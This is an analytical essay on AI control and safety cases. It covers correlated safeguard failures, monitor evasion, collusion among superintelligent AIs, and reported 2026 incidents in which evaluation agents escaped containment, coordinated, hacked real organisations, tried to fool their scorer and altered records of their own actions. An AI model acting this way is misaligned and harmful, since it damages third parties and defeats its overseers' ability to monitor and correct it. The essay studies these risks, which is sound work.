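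The developer could try to pass by showing that scheming is less likely. If f is 20%, p must be at most 5% to keep the risk from scheming within the 1% limit. But Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he would be surprised if developers could get their estimate of p below 5% before AI takes over most of the research inside AI companies. The developer could instead assume the AI is certainly scheming and pass a very conservative evaluation. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think that might be possible for weaker AIs but would be too hard for early transformative AI.

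### Why layers do not simply multiply

Developers often describe their safeguards as layers, which suggests that the layers' chances of failure can be multiplied together. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time.

Now suppose that some shared cause disables both layers 5% of the time. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so anyone who tests them separately will get the same results as before. In the other 95% of cases each layer fails independently with probability x, where

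0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10

so x is about 0.053. The chance that both fail is then

0.05 + 0.95x² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3%, more than five times the independent figure. Adding another layer that is vulnerable to the same cause hardly helps.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

If the chance of scheming is 20%, the remaining risk from scheming is 0.2% with two independent layers and about 1.05% with two layers that have the shared cause.

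With AI, shared causes are easy to find. One is that all copies of a model have the same training. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, whereas a model's copies are probably either all scheming or all not scheming. If one copy reviews another's work, the reviewer is most likely to be dishonest when the developer needs it to be honest.

Unreadable reasoning can be another shared cause of failure, because an AI that could plan at length without showing it would weaken both the monitoring and the test of the monitoring. Alignment and security can also fail together, as they did in Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

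Developers can reduce the problem by choosing safeguards that depend on different things. For example, a limit on what an AI can reach still works if the model reviewing its actions is dishonest. Developers can also test the safeguards together. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that control measures often interact in ways that can't be analysed separately, and they want evaluators to attack the whole set of measures the developer plans to use. Such a test accounts only for the shared weaknesses that the red team finds. The possibility that the red team also misses one is part of q.

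### How confidence falls as AI improves

The gap between people and AI is partly a matter of numbers. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris imagined a company in about 2028 with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 copies of its newest model, each working about sixteen times as fast as a person. The copies would do as much work as about 1.6 million people, or 1,600 for each researcher.

The staff could check only a small sample of that work. If they checked one action in a hundred at random, and a harmful plan needed five actions, they would have about a 95% chance of checking none of the five. Automated monitoring can direct people to suspicious actions, but it may be too slow if the AI does everything harmful within a few minutes. Carlsmith thinks developers could largely overcome both difficulties if they had trustworthy AI monitors and gave them enough computing power.

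He considers what he calls superhuman strategies much harder to deal with. Some are plans that people couldn't have thought of in advance, and others are plans that people can't recognise as harmful even while the AI is carrying them out. The first kind undermines restrictions, because developers can only block routes they have thought of, and red teaming, because a red team can't test an attack it can't imagine. The second kind also defeats human oversight.

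Recognising a harmful plan is usually easier than thinking of one. Human reviewers might therefore still catch an AI attempting something harmful after the red team could no longer predict what it would try. The safeguards might then still be working, but nobody could demonstrate this in advance, and a safety case has to do that.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, made a winning move that human experts hadn't anticipated, which is a harmless example of an unforeseen strategy. Greenblatt and Shlegeris imagine a more troubling case, in which a developer needs an AI to design new proteins and no human team can work out how a design functions, even after months of study. The team would at least know that it didn't understand the design, but the AI might instead produce something that looked ordinary and had a hidden effect. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry less about an AI that is superhuman only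 because it works fast or tries many possibilities, as long as people can understand each important step.

Control evaluations could stop being reliable at different levels of general intelligence, because a model might surpass the red team in one skill, such as hacking, before it does in others. Shlegeris expects the earliest schemers to be less capable than evaluators assume, later ones to match the worst-case assumptions, and still later ones to far exceed them. Control evaluations would probably overstate the risk from the earliest schemers and could badly understate the risk from the most powerful ones. *AI Control Safety Cases* sketches a safety case for schemers at about human level, and its presenter expected such cases to change as models improved.

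### Does it take a superintelligence to stop a superintelligence?

If people can't foresee or recognise an AI's plans, something more capable than people has to do the checking. Carlsmith concludes that controlling a superintelligence would require "safe access to superhuman cognitive labor". He has also considered the stronger claim that only another superintelligent agent, or a group of them, can prevent a superintelligent agent from having the power to take over. He named this the "need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" hypothesis.

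If the hypothesis is true, control of superintelligence is close to circular. The AIs doing the checking and the AI being checked could take over if they all cooperated, so the developer would have to prevent them from cooperating or have good reason to trust the checkers' motives. Trusting their motives would mean relying on alignment, which control was supposed to make unnecessary.

Carlsmith finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible but not obviously true. Superhuman checking might come from many weaker AIs working together, or from specialised systems that have no goals of their own. Some software can be mathematically proved to behave as intended, so even a very clever attacker would find no ordinary bugs in it. If recognising harmful behaviour remains much easier than planning it, a checker could be considerably less intelligent than the AI it watches. All of this depends on whether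 large amounts of weaker, trusted work can make up for a lack of intelligence, and nobody can test that against a superintelligence until one exists.

The other part of the argument is that superintelligent AIs could cooperate with each other. A developer can limit how they communicate, plant fabricated bad work to test whether the checker reports it, and have trusted reviewers look at the same material. The AIs would then have to coordinate without communicating and get it right the first time. Carlsmith thinks measures like these are useful against weaker AIs. He calls the approach "extremely dicey" against superintelligence, because the AIs might have ways of colluding that are as hard to foresee as their other plans. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think preventing collusion would be virtually impossible if the AIs could freely exchange messages that people can't read.

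Advocates of control reply that it could still help with AI that is only somewhat superhuman. Some describe developers using each controlled AI to find security holes before they build a stronger one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, however, think it possible but quite unlikely that clever control methods of the kind they favour could work on some generally superhuman systems, and they say their case for control doesn't depend on it. *The Case Against AI Control Research* is therefore right that the research doesn't aim to generalise to more powerful AI, although some of its results might.

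Carlsmith adds that control can be useful without succeeding completely, because a superintelligence has less reason to seek power if its only routes to it are difficult and uncertain. In the formula, if p was 20% and safeguards reduced f from 90% to 60%, they would remove six percentage points of risk, a worthwhile reduction. But nobody could confidently measure f for a system that capable, so a developer couldn't use the improvement to show that its system was safe. Beyond the point where evaluations work, control may still be a valuable extra layer, but a plan can't justify relying on it as the main barrier.

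### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have safety cases before frontier training. Traditional safety cases, as Feakins and colleagues describe them, are about whether a system is safe to deploy. Before training, there is no system on which to run a control evaluation. The developer would have to predict the model's abilities from smaller models and past trends, then check the prediction as training went on.

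Greenblatt and Shlegeris had already suggested that a developer could repeat the control evaluation at intervals during training, for instance each time effective compute quadrupled. Each result would need enough margin to cover the model's progress until the next test, and that margin might be too small if the model improved faster than expected.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might evade oversight. A safety case made before training would go further, because the developer would have to make the argument before anyone at the company had come to depend on the model.

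OpenAI has also reported that its newest model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, which makes any safety case based on control harder to support. If the loss of readable reasoning raised the chance of a decisive mistake in the evaluation from 4% to 19%, the real risk would rise from about 5% to about 20%, even with the measured risk unchanged at 1%.

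## What did the incidents of 2026 show about containment in practice?

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, attacked real organisations during tests that their developers believed were cut off from the outside world. Control evaluations, by contrast, use staged attacks. The 2026 attacks are the most direct public evidence of how containment, the part of control that limits what an AI can reach, works in practice. But nobody set them up to measure control, so conclusions drawn from them need some care.

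### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack before it decides what safeguards they need. In July 2026 it was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

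By 8 July some of the agents had reached the internet and found a way to leave each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took login credentials and some private data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the Redwood Research scientist whose case for control appears above.

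The agents were trying to pass their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks tried to trick the automated scorer instead, and sought information about it at Hugging Face. Their assumptions about how OpenAI was scoring them were wrong. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have got full marks by handing in answers they had worked out within hours of setting up the board.

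OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
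| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity against OpenAI itself, not from their attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The discovery came nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

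The main technical mistake was assuming that the agents were isolated from the internet. They had no direct access, but they could reach a shared internal service that had it. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but the agents got past it through flaws that nobody knew about. After the outage, OpenAI's engineers closed the routes they had found. But the agents had learned during training to look for such routes, and they found another within about a day of the restart.

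OpenAI had also run the tests without some of its usual protections. It turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, didn't cover these tests, although they already covered most of the company's internal use of coding agents and many of its training runs.

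### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began to check its own hacking tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. One lost credentials and had a database with several hundred rows of live data exposed. In another case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it collected to get into a security company.

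The breaches were possible because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the internet connection on. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that they did. The earliest breach, in April, went unnoticed for roughly three months. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three cases within two days. The two organisations it was able to reach hadn't noticed either.

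Spot checks would probably not have found the breaches sooner. With six bad runs among 141,006, a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them, and would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance. Checking the connection before the tests began would have taken much less work, and Anthropic lists it first among the precautions that could have helped.

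The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in. Anthropic says that newer models may be better behaved, but that three isolated cases can't establish this.

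### Finding out and telling others

A developer can be slow to discover an incident or slow to disclose it, and these delays have different remedies. OpenAI was slow to discover the Hugging Face attack but disclosed its role the day after discovering it. Anthropic took months to discover its breaches, three days to notify the affected organisations it could reach, and another three to tell the public. Both delays were long in Australia, where OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government in September.

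Better monitoring shortens the first delay but not the second. The total delay is what matters to the organisation under attack, because it can't change its passwords or check its records until somebody tells it.

Break-ins at real organisations are also only the most serious kind of failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of 122 runs, or about one run in twelve. The figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems, but it suggests lesser breaches may be much more common.

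### Scheming or pursuit of the task

OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to the way they pursued the task. During training, the research model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for probing the systems around it, and both behaviours became more common. It also rarely gave up. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic likewise saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. It called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although a month later it partly blamed alignment.

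The outside investigation mostly supports OpenAI's explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest, and it classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. The agents knew the attack was outside their task. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. At least 20% showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in altering parts of them in small experiments. When agents explained why, their aim was to fool the scorer.

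This doesn't fit the usual picture of scheming, because most of these agents described what they were doing in reasoning that OpenAI could have read at the time.

The investigation could still have missed something. It lasted six days on site and dealt almost entirely with events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set that period and could remove confidential information from the published account, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was removed without a note. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. An AI that was good at hiding its aims would also have left little evidence. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out stronger examples of deception, especially rare ones.

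If the explanation is right, it complicates a strategy built around scheming, because a catastrophe caused by agents like these would count towards r, the term in the earlier formula for risk from causes other than scheming. The worked example treated r as something control could not reduce. These incidents suggest that control could reduce part of it, since a barrier or monitor strong enough to stop a schemer would probably also stop an AI recklessly chasing a test score.

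But the strategy would have to cover more than the models a developer suspects of scheming, because a model nobody suspects can still break into another company. GPT-5.6 Sol shows why this is difficult, since some copies took part in the attack and others then helped investigate it. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

The incident also provides evidence about whether some AIs would report others. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

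The worst-case assumption that a model's copies can all follow one strategy looks less pessimistic after this incident. Hundreds of agents divided up the work and took orders from each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training that rewarded agents for working together. The agents needed a channel to coordinate, so the incident isn't evidence that copies can coordinate without communicating, which is harder.

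An AI as skilled as these agents but trying to stay hidden would probably have got out of the same tests and might have gone unnoticed for longer. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and earlier agents had been active enough to crash an internal service, yet OpenAI still took weeks to understand what was happening.

### How much follows for control

The incidents don't measure how well a full set of control measures works, because both companies had asked their models to hack and had switched off safeguards that they use in released products. Anthropic says that running a test this way is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The safety of these tests therefore depended on containment, which failed.

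Advocates of control can reasonably reply that containment failed because developers relied on a single barrier with little behind it, and that developers should add measures that don't share its weaknesses. OpenAI came to much the same conclusion and now wants several independent controls for each security objective. Some of the remedies are simple, such as confirming that a test is offline and monitoring the logs while it runs.

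OpenAI has published three findings that seem to support this view. First, its models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software the company uses in its products. Second, an AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. Third, OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

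The hundredfold reduction is the least relevant to control. OpenAI's product instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, which helps if the model tends to follow instructions, but a scheming model could ignore them. The reviewer and the monitors are better evidence because they don't depend on the model's cooperation, but OpenAI calls the reviewer results preliminary. Its claim about monitoring concerns its late-August system, after it had learned from the investigation what to look for, and these agents were writing their plans down. Nobody outside the company has published a check of these findings, since the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

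An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. The alert on 27 June led responders to the right test, but the test kept running. Under OpenAI's new default for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A critic could reply that the incidents still show how companies will apply control measures. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the best-resourced developers, and they were testing these models because the models might be capable of dangerous hacking. OpenAI had monitors that it says would have helped, but had not applied them to these tests. Anthropic listed sensible precautions afterward. Neither company lacked the technology, so better techniques alone would not have prevented the failures.

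The critic's point changes how a developer should estimate f, the chance that control fails against a scheming AI. Suppose that the safeguards fail 5% of the time when they are running, and that 10% of the AI's opportunities to do harm come in work the safeguards don't cover. If the AI always succeeds there, then

f = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

Making the safeguards five times better reduces f only to 10.9%. Cutting the uncovered work from 10% to 1% reduces it to about 6%. These figures are optimistic because they are calculated for an AI that attacks at random. A scheming AI that could tell which work was unmonitored would wait for it, and f could then be close to 1 however little work was unmonitored.

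Containment is especially hard to maintain during tests for dangerous abilities, because developers turn safeguards off to see what a model can do. As a result, some of the most capable and least understood models run with the least protection. Control evaluations have the same problem, since the red team trains a model to attack. A developer that relies on control therefore has to contain its tests at least as carefully as its products.

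The advocate is probably right that a full set of safeguards would have stopped these particular agents. But a plan that relies on control today depends on the measures a company actually uses, and the critic's reading is the better guide to those. OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, less than four weeks after it published its new safeguards. Developers could strengthen their case by publishing what share of their internal runs the monitors cover, how long staff take to respond to serious alerts, and how often they then stop the run.

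## Does control address the largest part of the danger?

The failures of 2026 came mostly from how companies applied their safeguards, and companies could correct those failures. John Wentworth raises an objection that would apply even if they did. In his essay *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), he argues that scheming by early transformative AI is a small part of the total risk, so perfect control of that AI would leave most of the danger unaddressed.

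### A small first risk and a large second one

Wentworth starts with a deliberately simple two-stage model. Developers first build early transformative AI, which he takes to be roughly as capable as a person, and then superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence will very probably kill everyone, or at least permanently disempower them, unless somebody solves some hard technical problems beforehand. Nobody currently knows how to solve them.

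Early transformative AI matters in this model mainly because people hope to use it to solve those problems. If it doesn't solve them, Wentworth expects a catastrophe in the second stage whether or not the first AI schemed. He has heard many researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2% to 20%, based on how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for the danger of early scheming, but thinks most of the risk comes later.

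Wentworth can accept that p × f in the earlier formula is as high as 20% for the first AI. He argues that safeguards on that AI reduce the risk from its successors only if the safeguards help people reach a real solution.

### How slop could lead to catastrophe

In the scenario Wentworth considers most likely, a company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research, and its safety team asks the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI's proposal is slop, but the team misses the flaw because it has experience only with weaker systems and can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The company then builds superintelligence using an alignment method that doesn't work.

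Every control measure could succeed in this story, and the proposal would still be wrong. The monitors would find no plot because there was none, and a researcher might even prove that the AI wasn't scheming.

Wentworth adds several variations. The company's leaders may never ask for a solution, or may want the safety team only for appearances. A large organisation may simplify a good solution until it stops working. The AI may flatter the team by arguing that the team's favourite ideas will succeed. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because it is easier to find an argument that satisfies these researchers than to solve the problem.

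One commenter objected that some of these are failures of leadership, which no technical research can fix, and that the rest would ruin any safety research. Wentworth replied that technical understanding changes how organisations behave. In a mature field such as electrical engineering, managers, regulators and average researchers can work from reliable models, so they are less likely to deceive themselves. But he agreed that several other kinds of safety research share the problem to some extent. His argument therefore counts against a good deal of current alignment work as well as control.

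### More generations, and methods that may not carry over

There may be many generations of AI between the first transformative one and superintelligence. Wentworth thinks this makes the task longer without changing its nature. The last generation before superintelligence has to work out how to align superintelligence, the generation before that has to get its successor to do so, and so on back to the people who build the first transformative AI. Each generation has to pass on correct work, so preventing it from attacking its developers isn't enough.

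If five handovers each have a 90% chance of passing on a real solution, and the chances are independent, all five will succeed only 59% of the time. Smaller steps might be easier, which would raise the 90%. But an unnoticed mistake at one step could mislead every later generation.

A defender of control might hope that its methods, or the lessons from using them, will still be useful later. Wentworth doubts this even for fairly modest changes in how AI works. He imagines developers scaling up AI reasoning until the written record of one system's thinking resembles the output of a whole society. People couldn't read much of it, and spot checks would mean little without the context. Some part of the record would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was well aligned. The record might also be a poor guide to what the system would do, just as a charity's staff can talk constantly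 about reducing poverty while the charity achieves something quite different.

Advocates of control already accept that it works only up to some level of AI capability. They disagree with Wentworth less about the methods than about how much of the danger comes from AIs below that level.

### A toy calculation

A commenter put invented numbers on the two-stage model. The first-stage risk is 10% and the second-stage risk is 99%, so the chance of surviving both is

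0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%

The commenter supposed that spending a billion dollars on control would cut the first-stage risk to 5%, while spending it on alignment would cut the second-stage risk to 98%. Control would then raise the chance of survival from 0.9% to 0.95%, and alignment would raise it from 0.9% to 1.8%, a gain eighteen times as large.

The next table repeats the calculation with a second-stage risk of 20%.

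| Change | Survival if second-stage risk starts at 99% | Survival if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 72% |
| First-stage risk falls from 10% to 5% | 0.95% | 76% |
| Second-stage risk falls by one percentage point | 1.8% | 72.9% |

With the lower starting risk, control is the better option. The same reduction in first-stage risk now adds 4 percentage points to the chance of surviving both stages, instead of 0.05, because people who survive the first stage are likely to survive the second.

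But the table assumes that the money spent on alignment still reduces risk by only one percentage point. The commenter had assumed that each billion roughly doubles the odds of survival at the stage it is spent on. Doubling the odds cuts a 20% second-stage risk to about 11%, which raises overall survival to 80% and puts alignment ahead again. To match control, alignment spending has to remove about 4.4 percentage points of second-stage risk when that risk is 20%, but only about a twentieth of a point when it is 99%. The ranking therefore depends on how much progress money can buy at each stage and on how dangerous each stage is, and nobody has good estimates of either.

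The commenter drew the opposite conclusion to Wentworth's. Even on the pessimistic figures, a billion dollars spent on control gives everyone an extra one-in-2,000 chance of survival, which is cheap, so the commenter would spend billions on both. This is a reply to a claim that control is worthless, but not to a claim that one more researcher would do more good elsewhere.

The calculation also treats the stages as separate, although what happens in the first could change the second. If control helped researchers get honest work from early AI, it would lower the second-stage risk too. In the pessimistic case, control would have to lower that risk from 99% to about 98.1% to match alignment spending. But if control raised it to just over 99.05%, for instance by suppressing the early warnings that Kulveit worries about losing, it would do more harm than good.

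### What the defenders replied

Buck Shlegeris called *The Case Against AI Control Research* a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but wrote in the discussion below the essay that it hadn't persuaded him that control should get less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thinks stopping scheming AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale is plainly valuable, and that sceptics have to show why people could ignore that danger. He admitted that he hadn't justified a figure in detail, which would require him to forecast, for example, whether escaped AIs might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise have avoided.

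About eight months later, Wentworth commented that nobody had fully argued the central disagreement, and he was content to leave it that way. He expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to deal with compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

In the original discussion, he gave some reasons to doubt the standard scheming story. The decisive AIs might arrive before there were huge numbers of brilliant ones. Reading an AI's written reasoning might still be enough to catch it. Scheming might not arise by default, or it might fail because the AIs didn't cooperate fully. The future might also be too strange for anyone's present picture of scheming to apply. He thinks these possibilities together are far more probable than the standard story.

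The evidence since then is mixed. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face described their plans openly and seem to have been trying to score well on a test, which fits Wentworth's expectation that scheming won't be the main problem at first. But hundreds of them cooperated, and OpenAI says its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor. These facts make two of his reasons less reassuring.

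Shlegeris's and Wentworth's main claims could both be true. Spending a fifth of the research effort on control is not too much for a danger with a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, even if a larger danger follows it. But giving control most of the effort would require a reason to think the second stage is fairly safe, and the case for control doesn't provide one.

### Faster research on both sides

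Even if early AI produces excellent research, companies may still use it to reach superintelligence before the safety work is done.

Suppose safety research would take people thirty years and building superintelligence would take them ten. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times faster, safety research takes three years and superintelligence takes one. Superintelligence still arrives first, but developers would need to delay it by two years instead of twenty, which is much easier to imagine. If AI made safety research only five times faster and work on superintelligence ten times faster, they would need a delay of five years.

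Whether control speeds up dangerous work depends on what it is used for. Measures that stop a scheming AI from sabotaging research help only where the AI would have sabotaged it. One participant in the discussion suggested that this favours safety, because a schemer would be more likely to hold back on safety research, and because clear scores make it harder to hold back on capability research. Another found this unclear, since a scheming AI also has reason to hold back on capability research that could produce a more powerful successor with different goals. Techniques for getting better research out of an AI that isn't scheming could help safety and capability research equally. Shlegeris doesn't count those techniques as control, though he supports work on them.

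### Research that a score can check

Recent experiments can test part of the slop premise. A commenter asked Wentworth whether people would really mistake slop for a solution while AIs were making verifiable discoveries in physics and biology. Wentworth expects the same AIs to make real discoveries in those fields while producing slop about alignment. Developers train AIs partly on judgements of their work. When the judges can check an answer, training rewards correct work, but when they can't, it also rewards work that appeals to their biases.

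In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge some research mainly by whether a number went up, such as a score on a test of honesty. In what he calls normal science, people rely on experiments, predictions and mathematics, but still have to judge which experiments matter and what the results mean. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His standard example is philosophy, and he also includes much of the work on safety cases and overall strategy. He thinks research is easiest to judge when a number settles the matter and hardest when it is conceptual, though he says it isn't yet clear that conceptual work will be much harder to automate.

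AIs are already good at improving measured scores. In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Five copies worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it and tested the model on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark that the copies had never used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

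On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The conditions favoured the AI, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI's figure came from the best of about 150 attempts. The result is still strong evidence that AI can do useful alignment research when it can measure its progress with a score. In a separate test, the AI did no better when it started from a human researcher's idea than when it chose its own direction.

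Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI re-ran the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became the reported method for any problem, although the researchers note that these AIs made little effort to hide their cheating.

A method can also score well while reducing a model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged these abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues disclose this and say the check can rule out a collapse but can't establish that abilities are unchanged. A safety team with less time might see that a method passed and miss the drop.

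A good score also does not guarantee good behaviour after release. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment as severe as its models showed in the 2026 hacking incidents. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on alignment is harder to get.

### Research that needs judgement

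AI does much worse when it has to decide what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing power for experiments. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' results as they would any submission.

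The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall. Both times, the agents began with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up too early and wrote up a negative result. One reviewer complained that the agents had tried a few signals from inside a model, failed, and concluded that no useful signals existed.

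The agents also used feedback badly. They had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed the serious ones with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. Both runs ended with more than half the money for running the model unspent.

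Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they got similar results, so the weakness wasn't limited to one model. They plan further tests with newer models.

These results support Wentworth's view that AI is weaker where judgement matters, but the papers aren't the slop he fears, which is dangerous because it looks sound. Both the experts and the AI's own reviewer could see that these papers weren't sound. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. A safety team that received papers like these would know it had no solution and could decide not to go ahead.

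Two things could make the errors harder to see. First, the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, whereas a safety team will give its AI a problem that nobody has solved. Second, developers might use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers, which Kirgis and colleagues suggest may be possible. If those reviewers consistently miss some kinds of faults, the training would tend to leave those faults in place while removing the others.

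### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute develop this worry in detail in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They set scheming aside to ask what else could go wrong. They focus on research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is wrong in consistent ways, such as deciding what a test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one, or combining many findings into a single estimate of risk.

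People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. AI can produce more work than anyone can review carefully, and it may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

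The errors may also be correlated, because copies of one model share their training. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers which each suggest that the next AI isn't scheming, but which all depend on one assumption about how AIs work. Suppose that scheming seemed as likely as not beforehand, and that each paper, taken alone, doubles the odds against it. If the papers were independent, the ten together would make the odds 1,024 to one, and the chance of scheming would be about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers tell us nothing. The chance of scheming is then

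0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 5.1%

This is about fifty times higher, although each paper may be correct given its assumption. Ten more papers of the same kind would hardly change it.

In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Later experiments and theory forced physicists to abandon the idea. But a company that wrongly concludes its next AI is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

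Carlsmith is more hopeful. He wants developers to aim first for an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is easier than aligning superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that they could reach that goal mostly through experiments. AIs could then run huge numbers of tests to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, developers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. If a checking method worked on many questions with known answers, people would have some reason to trust it on questions whose answers are unknown.

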